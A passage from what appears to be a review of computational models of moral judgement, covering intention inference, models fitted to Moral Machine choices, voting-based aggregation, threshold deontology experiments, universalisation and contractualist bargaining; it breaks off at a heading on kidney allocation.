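Trolley stories usually describe what happens without saying what the bystander wants. Mikhail fills the gap by assuming that observers presume innocence. If an action has a good effect and a bad one, they take the good effect to be the goal unless they have evidence otherwise. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) tested this assumption in *Presumed Innocent* and found support for it among adults and preschool children. The answers about Hank also fit the assumption, since participants in all 11 arrangements were more likely to say that he acted to save people than that he acted to kill.

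Other evidence suggests that people can also presume guilt. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) argues that observers treat suffering as evidence that someone intended it, even when told otherwise. It links this to the Knobe effect, in which people call a bad side effect intentional more readily than a good one. The two presumptions may apply to different situations, since a rescue offers an innocent explanation that many harmful acts lack.

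The Knobe effect is a deeper problem for these models because it reverses the order of reasoning in both Mikhail's and Kleiman-Weiner's, which go from intention to verdict. If people first judge an act to be bad and then describe its effects as intended, their answers about permissibility and intention will still agree, and a model can predict both without reproducing how people reached them. The questions about Hank cannot rule this out, because participants judged both for the same acts.

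Experiments that vary the structure of the story provide better evidence. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) used newly generated dilemmas and found that people judged harm less permissible and more intentional when it was a means to an end. Whether the harm was avoidable had a larger effect on both judgements. The estimated effect on permissibility was 0.24 for avoidable harm and 0.09 for harm as a means. Whether the agent acted or failed to act had no credible effect.

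Mikhail's trees do not explain why avoidable harm seems more intentional, since they classify a side effect the same way whether or not it was avoidable. The Kleiman-Weiner model might explain this, because when an agent accepts a death that would not otherwise have happened, observers have more reason to suspect that the agent wanted it.

It is also uncertain how much intention matters outside the societies psychologists usually study. Mikhail describes the moral faculty as a property of the species. The consistent order of the three trolley cases supports him, but Awad and colleagues cite research in which people in some small-scale societies judge accidental and intentional wrongs almost alike. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, accordingly treat the influence of a wrongdoer's intentions as conditional. A universal moral grammar could allow for such variation, as Chomsky's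 does for languages, but it would need to specify what can vary.

Later work has tried to replace some of the assumptions that modellers supply by hand. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) proposes a way to infer intentions from data and a causal model, and warns that people's intuitive inferences about purposes may be biased. Correcting those biases could make a method more accurate about what agents intend but worse at predicting how observers judge them. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) address the weights on different people's lives, such as the value of 30 for a brother. In their model, people learn these weights by inferring, from a few observed choices and judgements, the general principles others use to value one another.

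## Fitting weights to millions of Moral Machine choices

MoralDM was tested on 16 dilemmas, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model on 11 arrangements of people on trolley tracks. The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, recorded about forty million choices. With that many choices, a modeller can estimate how much weight people give to each feature of a dilemma and check how well a weighted sum of those features describes their choices.

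### The website and its dilemmas

Every dilemma shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the user chooses which it should do. Each group has one to five characters drawn from 20 types, such as a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor, a criminal or a dog. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports about 2.3 million volunteers.

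Each session has 13 dilemmas, one of which is completely random. The other twelve come in pairs, and each pair contrasts two groups on species, number, age, gender, fitness or social status. For example, an age dilemma might set two boys against two elderly men. The site also varies which group the car is heading for, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

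Awad and colleagues measured how much each feature changed the probability that users would spare a group, averaged over all the other features. Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. They also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but only weakly preferred to let the car stay on course. Researchers have since used these effects as a benchmark for language models, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026).

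The weak preference for staying on course contrasts with the refusals that Ritov and Baron's dilemmas reportedly produced, but the dilemmas differ in kind. A Moral Machine user redirects a car that is already about to kill somebody. Waldmann and Dieterich call this an agent intervention, and their subjects also tended to favour it when it saved more people. Nobody on the website has to push a victim into the car's path, so the data cannot show how much weight people would give to doing so.

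### From features to a probability

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, modelled the choices between two groups of pedestrians. Their model first gives each side a value,

v = Σ uᵢnᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ.

Here nᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side, and uᵢ is the weight of one such character. In the second sum, which covers moral principles, fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to the side and 0 otherwise, and λₘ is the principle's weight. One principle penalises a side if the car must swerve to save it, and another penalises a side whose pedestrians are crossing illegally.

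The model then converts the difference between the two values into a probability:

P(save left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v_left − v_right))).

If the sides have equal values, the probability is one half. As the difference grows, the probability approaches 0 or 1 along an S-shaped logistic curve.

This is a random-utility model. It assumes that a person values each side at the weighted sum plus a random amount, which allows people to disagree and to be inconsistent. The distribution of the random amount determines the formula for the probability of each choice. The Gumbel distribution, a standard option, gives the logistic curve. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

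Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that each adult has a weight of 0.7, swerving has a penalty of 0.3 and illegal crossing has a penalty of 1.0. A car is heading for some adults who are crossing illegally, while two adults are crossing legally in the other lane.

| Dilemma and model | Value of saving the larger group | Value of saving the two | Probability of saving the larger group |
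|---|---|---|---|
| Three against two, counting lives only | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| Three against two, with both penalties | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| Five against two, with both penalties | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.69 |

With the penalties, the model predicts that most people will let three pedestrians die to save two, but will swerve to save five. A model that only counted lives would never predict the first choice. The two penalties together are worth 1.3/0.7, or about 1.9 lives. They work like the fixed penalty c in the convoy example, except that the modeller estimates them from millions of choices.

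*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the research, compared several such models on about 12.5 million decisions. A model that gave every character the same weight, including pets, predicted 57.1% of the decisions not used to fit it. Separate weights for each type of character raised this to 73.2%, and adding the two penalties raised it to 76.3%.

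Most of the errors behind the 57.1% score probably come from ties, and few from users who preferred to save fewer lives. The website's dilemmas about species, age, gender and social status all have equal numbers on each side. A simple count of characters therefore gives a tie in at least eight of the 13 dilemmas in a session, and the model can only guess. This makes the score different from the failure of utility theory in the MoralDM tests.

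### Weights for persons and groups

Agrawal and colleagues gave everyone the same weights. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) estimated a separate set for each person, although a session provides only 13 answers. Kim and colleagues made this feasible in two ways.

The model first uses a table of ones and zeros to convert 24 characters and circumstances into 18 abstract features. A female doctor, for instance, counts towards both "female" and "doctor", so a user's choices about her are also evidence of how that user would treat a female athlete.

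Their second step was to treat each person as a member of a group. In their hierarchical Bayesian model, the weights wᵢ of person i come from a normal distribution around the group's average weights:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ_group).

The matrix Σ_group describes how much members' weights on each feature vary and which weights tend to go together. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, a user's choice about an infant changes the estimates of both weights. When someone's answers provide no information about a feature, the model uses the group average. The group could be a country, and the researchers illustrated the method with 99 Danish users.

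Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model by fitting it to each user's first eight answers and predicting the remaining five. They varied the number of users from 4 to 128 and compared the model with three simpler ones. Two gave everyone the same weights, either on characters or on abstract features. The third fitted each person's weights separately, without using the rest of the group. The hierarchical model outperformed the others and became steadily more accurate as the researchers added users. The third model did not improve, because each person's weights were fitted only to that person's eight answers.

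Kim and colleagues also looked at response times for 22,451 judgements by 1,727 American users. Users took longer over dilemmas for which the model gave a probability close to one half. The team considers this evidence that the model represents well how people resolve dilemmas. The response times do show that the model's probabilities can be used to identify difficult dilemmas, which choices alone could not confirm. But they do not show that people compute a weighted sum, because people would also hesitate over a close call if they were weighing two rules against each other or imagining the victims.

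Agrawal's penalty for illegal crossing is the same for any number of pedestrians, whereas Kim's red-light feature counts them, so its effect grows with the group. This resembles the choice between a fixed penalty and a multiplier in the convoy dilemma. In the worked example, a penalty of one third per person would leave the probability of saving three pedestrians at 0.35 but lower the probability of saving five from 0.69 to 0.53.

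### A neural network as a benchmark

An accuracy of 76% is hard to judge without knowing how much better a model could do. Agrawal and colleagues estimated this with a neural network, a flexible program that can learn almost any pattern from enough data. They gave it the same information as the choice model but did not require it to use a weighted sum. They used 15,226,477 decisions about pedestrians and tested each model on dilemmas that were not in its training data.

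With small samples, the choice model did better than the network. The network overtook it only when the data set became large, which meant people's choices contained regular patterns that the choice model missed. The researchers then looked for the dilemmas where the two models disagreed most, worked out what the choice model lacked, added it and repeated the process. They call this "scientific regret minimization".

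Researchers usually look for dilemmas where a model differs most from the data. Agrawal and colleagues argue that in a huge data set, the largest differences tend to be noise. In their most extreme case, a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. More than 99% of the 649 recorded answers were to kill the people, compared with only 11% to 26% in 44 similar dilemmas.

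The researchers were right to distrust this result, but ordinary disagreement between users could not explain it. If the network was roughly correct in predicting that about 17% of people would kill the humans, the chance that 645 out of 649 independent users would do so is practically zero. It is more likely that the records are faulty, perhaps because a script submitted the same answer repeatedly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which reuses the data, screens out bots before estimating preferences.

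Disagreements between the two models were more informative. In one dilemma from the earlier version of the research, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in the car's path, and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. Of the users who saw it, 78% saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the choice model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing outweighed the difference between the values it assigned to the woman and the cat. The researchers therefore added a principle that favours humans whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals. They found a similar problem with old and young characters, and later added combinations of principles.

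| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| A weight for each character only | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| With principles for the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts and combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is an estimate of the noise ceiling, since a model that does not know who is answering can do no better than give the most common answer to each dilemma. The final choice model is 3.6 points below this ceiling, but the real gap is probably smaller because the researchers calculated the ceiling from the same answers it was scored on, which inflates it. For example, if only one user saw a dilemma, that user's answer is automatically the most common one.

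The process also revealed three subtler patterns, which the team tested in preregistered experiments with new participants. First, people were less willing to save a criminal over a dog than to save other humans over a dog. Second, people penalised children more for crossing illegally if an adult was with them, and the results supported three of the four predictions of this responsibility effect. Third, people gave some pedestrians less benefit of the doubt when there was no signal. In that case, 14% saved a man in the car's path over a woman in the other lane, compared with an average of 25% for legal and illegal crossings. There was no reliable difference of this kind when the woman was in the car's path.

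Agrawal and colleagues describe their final model as entirely interpretable. It is easier to inspect than a neural network with over three thousand parameters, but it has about 210 weights, which can be misleading when read separately. In one of the team's other models, a man has a weight of 0.69 and a dog 0.15. In the final model, the figures are 0.339 and 0.333, because a separate principle favouring humans over animals, with a weight of 1.03, accounts for most of the difference. Someone who read only the weights for man and dog would wrongly conclude that users valued them about equally.

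The six contrasts that improved the model first are the ones the website's designers used to generate the dilemmas. Users may well have noticed and responded to these contrasts without being told about them. But the improvement could depend on how the website constructs its cases, and the team did not test the fitted weights on other kinds of dilemmas.

### From fitted weights to votes

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad described the Moral Machine's original purpose as purely descriptive. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used the data to build a system that could make decisions for a car. How to compute such decisions is a separate question from whether majority views should settle them.

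Their system has four steps. First, it collects comparisons from people, here 18,254,285 from 1,303,778 users. Second, it fits a set of weights β for each user. The model is much like Agrawal's, but it assumes normally distributed noise, so the probability that a user prefers outcome x to outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Third, the system averages the weights of all the users. Fourth, when a dilemma arises, it chooses the outcome with the highest value under the average weights.

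Using the average model saves time, because a car with failing brakes could not run 1.3 million separate models before it had to act. It also removes the need to choose a voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the outcome with the highest average value wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats voters equally, treats options equally and never penalises an option for gaining support. Many common rules meet these conditions, including plurality voting. However, the proof applies to the preferences that the average model generates, which can differ from those of individual users.

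For example, if two users favour outcome A by 1 unit each and a third favours B by 3, the average favours B by a third of a unit because the third user's weights are larger. But in a vote, A would get about 56% on average, since the first two users each have an 84% probability of choosing A and the third has almost none.

Cases like this seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the average model picked the same winner as a simulated vote of the individual fitted models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how much is lost by averaging, not agreement with people, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million users would have voted on the test dilemmas.

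The individual models are also unlikely to be accurate. Users answered about 14 comparisons each, while the model has 23 features, so many different sets of weights would fit the same person's answers. In the team's simulations, which used only 10 features, the method picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across users. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but a bias that many users share would not cancel out. They suggest Kim's hierarchical model as a remedy. They also cite a related project on distributing donated food, in which many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons and the models predicted about 90% of their choices.

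*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* instead deals with the shortage by keeping only users who gave between 100 and 500 responses. This provides more evidence about each person but leaves a sample of unusually keen players.

Averaging can also reward people for exaggerating, since larger weights have more influence. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses a simplified population of two groups that can misreport their preferences. When the groups reach a stable pair of strategies, where neither gains by changing its report, the majority gets its way in every case. Moral Machine users had little reason to exaggerate because they were not setting the rules for real cars, but voters in a working system would have a reason.

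*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also reuses the Moral Machine data, with countries as the voters. It fits one set of weights for each of 137 countries, then has the resulting models choose one outcome from each of 10,000 pairs. Each outcome's features are random numbers between −1 and 1, so an outcome could include −0.4 doctors. These pairs are useful for comparing voting methods, but they cannot test the models against human judgement because no person could choose between such outcomes.

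### Who answered, and what they could say

The Moral Machine's users were self-selected, and among those who completed an optional survey, most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census survey data on age, gender, income and education. This did not change the direction or order of the effects, apart from the small preference between pedestrians and passengers. They also found that countries with similar cultures gave similar answers, which would be unlikely if people had clicked at random.

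Reweighting cannot correct for differences that the survey did not measure, such as how seriously people took the game. Agrawal's follow-up experiments suggest that these differences matter. In one dilemma, a criminal is crossing illegally in the car's path and a dog is in the other lane. On the website, 37% of users saved the criminal, compared with 63% of the paid participants, who also had to pass attention checks. Both groups treated criminals worse than other humans, but their majorities chose differently in three of the six versions of this dilemma, so a model that matched the majority of users would have given the wrong answer for the participants.

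The website also gave users only two options. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked British and American participants how manufacturers should program self-driving cars. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. Another group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did. In another experiment, 89.9% preferred a car that ignored age, gender and status to one that took them into account.

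This is a serious problem for anyone who interprets fitted weights as what people want. A logistic model of the forced answers would give women an advantage of ln(0.877/0.123), or about 2, which is worth nearly three lives in the worked example. Yet almost nobody wanted gender to count when they had the option to say so. The model gives a consistent preference a large weight, even if people use it only to break ties. The website's gender dilemmas do little to expose this mistake because they always have equal numbers on both sides, so users never have to give up an extra life to favour one gender.

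The website's builders replied in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) that Bigman and Gray's first two options used the word "kill" and the third did not. A car that treats everyone equally could also be described as one that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. When Bigman and Gray used less favourable wording in a second experiment, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

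After a session, users could also move a slider for each feature to show how much it should matter, with the middle meaning equal treatment. In the builders' unpublished data from 585,531 users, the most common position favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common position was equality, which fits the weaker effects in the main data. The two sets of answers differed most clearly on social status, where users favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider.

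These answers support the builders on age and Bigman and Gray on status, but they are not independent of the dilemmas. Each slider started near the preference that the website had estimated from the user's choices, which could have pulled the answers towards that estimate. Looking only at sliders that users moved, as the builders also did, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a user may move a slider only a short way.

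The victims are also highly simplified. Their characteristics, such as being a doctor or a criminal, are always known, and everyone the car hits is certain to die. Awad and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that this certainty was technologically unrealistic, but considered it necessary to keep the project manageable. Noothigattu and colleagues likewise regard the lack of probabilities and degrees of injury as a limitation. A real dilemma might involve a small risk to five people and a large risk to one, and the choices made on the website provide no direct evidence of how people would weigh those risks.

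## Rules that give way when enough is at stake

Baron and Leshner asked people to weigh small risks of harm against large benefits, a trade-off the Moral Machine did not include. A strict rule cannot explain the answers, because people who said they would accept a new crop only if it did no harm at all sometimes approved it anyway when harm was unlikely enough.

### Absolute values at long odds

Forty-nine people answered a web questionnaire in the role of a US regulator deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. Each case paired one of three benefits, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, with one of four harms, such as the extinction of a wild plant. For each of the 12 pairs, subjects rated 16 combinations of probabilities, then said whether the wheat was acceptable if the harm was unlikely enough. Those who would accept it only if there was no harm,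 or would reject it even then, counted as having a protected value for that pair.

| Chance of harm | No protected value, benefit certain | No protected value, benefit 10% likely | Protected value, benefit certain | Protected value, benefit 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 49% | 43% | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 38% | 28% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 23% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 13% | 8% | 1% |

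The percentages are the share of cases in which subjects approved the wheat. If a harm were infinitely bad, a one-in-ten-million chance of it would be infinitely bad too, and no benefit could justify the risk. Protected values made approval much less likely but did not rule it out.

Baron and Leshner tested whether people treat a probability of one in ten million as zero. They gave 52 people a questionnaire on ten issues, including extinctions and refusing cancer surgery to someone who cannot pay. The questionnaire varied the number of harmful events, from 1 to 125, as well as their probability. When the risk was a one-in-ten-million chance of a single event, people with protected values accepted it more than half the time. They accepted the risk less often as the number of events rose, which rounding the probability to zero would not explain. Their sensitivity to quantity did not differ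 reliably from that of people without protected values.

The questionnaire did not let anyone rate a worse case above a milder one, so careless answers could only add to the apparent sensitivity in this result. People's answers also depended on the order of the questions. For protected values, they accepted 36% of the risks if they rated the risks first, but 18% if they stated their values first. People who have just called a value absolute may try to stay consistent with that answer.

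### A rule with a limit

Threshold deontology is a philosophical view on which a rule against causing harm holds until the alternative becomes bad enough. MoralDM's order-of-magnitude comparison was an attempt at a similar switch, but threshold deontology can state the switching point directly. If an act prevents S deaths and causes K, the act is permissible when

S − K > t, or, in another version, S / K > r.

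The first condition sets a threshold t on the difference between the number of people saved and the number killed, and the second sets a threshold r on their ratio. Diverting the convoy saves 1,000 people and kills 100, so the difference is 900 and the ratio is 10. The first condition therefore permits diverting the convoy if t is 500 but not if t is 2,000, and the second permits it if r is 5 but not if r is 20. An absolute ban has an infinite threshold, while a plain sum of lives requires only that the act save more people than it kills.

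A weighted sum that includes acts is harder to distinguish from a threshold. When the choice is between acting and doing nothing, t has the same effect on the choice as a fixed penalty on causing deaths, and r has the same effect as a multiplier on each death caused, so yes-or-no answers about the convoy cannot distinguish the two models.

The two views can lead to different choices when there are several ways to act. Suppose the convoy could also split up, so that 20 people die in the first camp and 90 in the second. On one reading of threshold deontology, the rule stops applying once the threshold is passed, and only the total number of deaths matters. A person with an r of 5 would then send every truck to the second camp, because 100 deaths are better than 110. Someone who instead counts each death they cause as five would score sending every truck there at −500 and splitting the convoy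 at −190, so they would split it. Both people would have diverted the convoy in the original dilemma.

### Five experiments on ratios

*Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's judgements fit threshold deontology. Each participant read one of two stories and rated, from −5 to 5, how confident they were that the person in it should act. In the first story, a plan to save people from a terrorist attack requires killing bystanders. In the second, a rocket can destroy a missile heading for a house, but the explosion will kill people in a field below.

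| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Share in favour of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, terrorist attack | 110 | Kill 99 to save 100; kill 1 to save 2; kill 1 to save 100; 2% chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 27%; 48%; 80%; 82% |
| 2a, terrorist attack | 135 | Kill 1 to save 2; 10 to save 20; 100 to save 200 | 49%; 48%; 59% |
| 2b, missile | 129 | The same numbers | 80%; 80%; 77% |
| 3, missile | 616 | Expected ratio of 1.25, 2 or 5, with different probabilities of killing | 72%; 74%; 88% |
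| 4, missile | 603 | The same ratios, with different probabilities that the missile would hit | 53%; 68%; 71% |

The expected ratio is the expected number of lives saved divided by the expected number lost. For example, saving 5 people at a 1% risk of killing 100 has the same expected ratio as saving 5 by killing 1 for certain.

Experiment 1 is the best evidence against both simpler theories. If people only counted lives and sometimes made mistakes, at least half should still favour killing 99 to save 100, but only 27% did. An absolute ban can't explain why 80% favoured killing one to save 100. Because the researchers assigned people to the stories at random, the rise from 27% to 80% suggests that about half of people would switch somewhere between those two ratios. That estimate is rough because each version had fewer than 30 readers on average.

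The convoy's ratio of 10 lies between the ratios of 2 and 100 in this experiment. If people judged the two stories alike, between about half and four-fifths would divert the trucks. That range fits the responses of Bartels and Medin's students better than it fits the majority refusal that Dehghani and colleagues used as their standard.

Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that people respond to the ratio of lives saved to lives taken rather than the difference. Their first two experiments support this: 80% favoured killing 1 to save 100, but 59% favoured killing 100 to save 200, although the differences are almost the same (99 and 100). A fixed penalty predicts nearly equal support in the two cases, so a multiplier describes the answers better. However, the comparison is between separate small samples, and the researchers acknowledge that experiments 2a and 2b could reliably detect only fairly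 large effects of the difference.

The results with probabilities fit a threshold on the expected ratio less well. Changing the probability of killing made no reliable difference when the expected ratio stayed the same. But 84% favoured acting when the missile was certain to hit the house, compared with 40% when it had a 1% chance of hitting a proportionally larger group. The probability of the benefit also mattered more in the wheat experiment. Among people with protected values, making the benefit ten times less likely cut approval from 43% to 13%, while making the harm a hundred times more likely cut it only to 28%. A threshold on the expected ratio would predict a larger drop from the change in harm.

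The threshold also seems to depend on the story. Killing one to save two had 48% support in the terrorist story and 80% in the missile story. Ryazanov and colleagues link this difference to the missile story's concrete detail. But the terrorist plan works only if the bystander dies, whereas the deaths in the field in the missile story are a side effect, so the models of intention in the earlier section could also explain the difference. A single threshold rule for both stories would have to specify how causal structure changes the threshold.

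Ryazanov and colleagues argue that only threshold deontology is consistent with the full set of judgements, though they accept that people may reach those judgements in some other way. A weighted sum that counts deaths caused by acting more heavily would also fit the main results. Each participant judged only one story, so the experiments don't show whether any individual has a stable switching point. Repeated choices by the same person could test this. Someone with a sharp threshold would switch from no to yes once, at about the same ratio each time, while someone using a noisy weighted sum would gradually become more likely to act as the ratio rose.

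### What if everyone felt free to do it?

A threshold describes when a rule gives way but not where the rule comes from. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, propose that people sometimes create rules by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to act a certain way. "Felt free" matters because society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but not if everyone felt free to become one, since most people don't want to.

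The main test concerns 20 holidaymakers fishing in a lake. A powerful new hook lets its user catch more fish. One or two people could use it harmlessly, but the fish would die out if more than seven people used it. One of the holidaymakers, John, wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, nobody else is interested. In the other, everyone else would like to use it but has decided not to because they worry about the fish. John's own use does no damage in either version, so a model based on actual outcomes gives the same answer for both.

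Universalisation gives different answers. Let n be the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and U(n) the total utility if they all did. The model is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β)),

where τ sets how strongly the imagined outcome affects the judgement and β sets a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. For illustration, let U be 0 if the fish survive and −1 if they die out, with τ at 3 and β at −1.5. The probability of calling John's act acceptable is then 0.82 when nobody else is interested and 0.18 when everyone is.

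Among about 600 people, 76% accepted John's act when the others had no interest and 44% when they did. To test whether people had taken the others' restraint as a sign of a local norm, Levine and colleagues ran a version in which the others always avoided the hook out of commitment to traditional fishing. Acceptance was 93% when the fish could not run out and 51% when they could, although the norm was the same. In another version, John ran a tour boat and his profits did not depend on the fish. Acceptance still fell, from 71% to 42%, so people were considering everyone's welfare as well as whether John's plan would defeat itself.

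In a further experiment, 350 people judged John's act at six levels of interest, with 0 to 19 other people interested in using the hook. For some participants, the fish were in danger once between four and seven people used the hook, and for others between 10 and 13. Overall, 55% of participants always accepted the act, 18% always rejected it, and 27% changed their answer between levels. In the last group, acceptance dropped mainly at the point where the fish would die out.

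Levine and colleagues fitted the formula only to the 27% of people whose answers varied. They compared two versions using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better. The version using other people's ratings of how bad each outcome would be scored 609, and the version assuming a sudden collapse scored 621. Both versions are forms of universalisation, so the comparison doesn't test universalisation against its rivals. Selecting people whose answers varied also made some fit likely. But it did not guarantee that the drop would move with the danger point, and the model reproduced that shift with the same τ and β in both conditions.

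The researchers excluded 394 of the 1,000 participants in the first hook experiment and half of the 700 in the last because they failed control questions, including one about whether they accepted that nobody else would use the hook. The exclusions make it less likely that ordinary fear of overfishing explains the result, but they also make it harder to say how common universalisation is.

### Exceptions to the queue

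People also have to decide when to break an existing rule. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the rule against jumping a queue. They analysed answers from 301 people about 25 short stories set in a deli, at airport security or outside a bathroom. For example, one customer has dropped a soup spoon and needs a new one, and another is diabetic and urgently needs sugar.

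Participants said whether jumping the queue was acceptable. They also rated how it would affect the person jumping and the people waiting, and how everyone would be affected if all those in the same situation did it. This last rating, which measures universalisation, correlated most strongly with acceptability. Asking for the ratings before or after the judgement made no detectable difference. Even so, some people may have rated general adoption more favourably because they had already decided that an exception was fine.

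Approval varied by degrees across the stories. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that people were not applying a simple rule such as "you may jump the queue if you don't want the main service". But the group's answers would also vary by degrees if people applied the same rule and disagreed about what the main service is. The researchers acknowledge that "main service" is open to interpretation.

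Their model is a network with three layers. Features of the scenario, such as the place and the reason for jumping, affect people's evaluations of the consequences, which in turn affect the judgement. A direct link from scenario to judgement represents quick rule-following, and a path through the evaluations represents slower thought. The researchers used significance tests to decide which links to include but did not report how accurately the network predicts judgements, so its fit cannot be compared with the other models' fit.

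In the tests, the benefit to the person jumping the queue had no effect on the judgement, although a model that judges by a weighted sum of everyone's welfare would have to include it. However, the question about benefit may have measured need badly, because the ratings did not reliably depend on the reason for jumping, even though the reasons ranged from a diabetic's need for sugar to a wish for another soda. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a follow-up with 403 subjects and a fourth setting, a classroom, in which the stories directly varied the delay, the need and whether the person was defeating the purpose of the queue.

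### Agreements people would have made

Another reason to break a rule is that the person it protects would consent. This reason comes from contractualism, the view that morality rests on agreements that benefit everyone involved. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, reviews experiments on this idea. In one set, a stranger offers someone a large sum, such as a million dollars, to paint a neighbour's house blue without asking the neighbour. Many participants thought it acceptable to take the offer if the sum was large enough to compensate the neighbour. They were also more willing to break the rule if the neighbour was reasonable and likely to agree.

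Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, define the ideal agreement as the one that maximises the Nash product. This is each person's gain over what they would have had without the agreement, multiplied together:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N.

Suppose the stranger pays 10 units and the paint costs the neighbour 2. If the painter passes on y units, the painter gains 10 − y and the neighbour gains y − 2. The product of these gains is greatest when y is 6 and each gains 4. If the stranger offered only 1 unit, no payment could leave both of them better off, so the rule would still apply.

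Working out such bargains takes effort, so the theory subtracts a penalty for effort from the expected Nash product of each method of deciding, such as following a rule or imagining a negotiation. A resource-rational agent picks the method with the highest result. It should therefore follow rules in routine cases and imagine a negotiation when the stakes are high enough to justify the effort. Le Pargneux reports that Trujillo and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to judgements about property damage. Only about a third of participants switched between the two methods, the behaviour that gives the theory its name. Another third only bargained, and a third only followed rules.

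For the experiment in their 2025 paper, Levine, Franklin and colleagues tested language models rather than people. Models told to imagine a negotiation scored almost perfectly, while models told to follow rules did worse on cases where breaking a rule would benefit everyone. The researchers had labelled the correct answers according to the contractualist ideal, so the scores are evidence that models can apply the method, but not that it describes human judgement.

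The formula does not specify when the imagined bargain takes place, and in the convoy case the modeller's choice of timing settles the answer. If the refugees bargain once the trucks are on their way, no diversion benefits everyone, however many people are in the second camp, because the 100 people in the first camp would die and could not be compensated. If they had to agree before knowing which of the 1,100 refugees they would be, each would face a 9% chance of death if the trucks were diverted and a 91% chance if they were not, so all would choose diversion. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) models the bargain as an exchange of competing reasons, but a modeller would still have to decide which reasons the refugees could give when the bargain takes place.

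### Choices that would separate the accounts

Each account implies that a different change to a story would affect people's judgements. An absolute ban implies that none of the changes below would affect them.

| Change to the story | Account that predicts an effect | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The act saves more people and kills the same number | Threshold or weighted sum | Support rose from 48% to 80% when killing one saved 100 people, not two |
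| More people would like to do the same, but none of them will | Universalisation | Acceptance of the new hook fell from 76% to 44% |
| Compensation goes to the person harmed instead of to someone else | Bargaining | Participants thought it best to pay the owner of the damaged property |

Some of the evidence on compensation comes from a game with real stakes, in which Le Pargneux and colleagues let players destroy another person's lottery ticket to obtain extra ones. Most judged it best to destroy the ticket and share the extra tickets with its owner. They preferred this to leaving the ticket alone, as a strict rule would require, and to giving extra tickets of higher value to a third player, which would have produced the greatest total benefit.

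These results support each account in the kind of story its proponents designed, with different people in each case, but they do not establish which account explains refusals in the convoy dilemma. Changing that dilemma would be more informative. People may refuse because aid deliveries would become unreliable if every official felt free to redirect them. In that case, refusals should rise when the story says that many officials would like to redirect aid but will not. If people instead have a threshold, refusals should fall as the second camp grows, whatever the other officials want.

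## Kidney allocation and people whose answers change

Each participant in the threshold experiments answered once, about one story, whereas researchers who study kidney allocation have asked the same people the same question as many as twenty times. The kidney dilemmas are also closer to a real decision than the convoy or the trolley, because several countries already use algorithms to match kidney donors with patients.

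### Breaking a tie between patients

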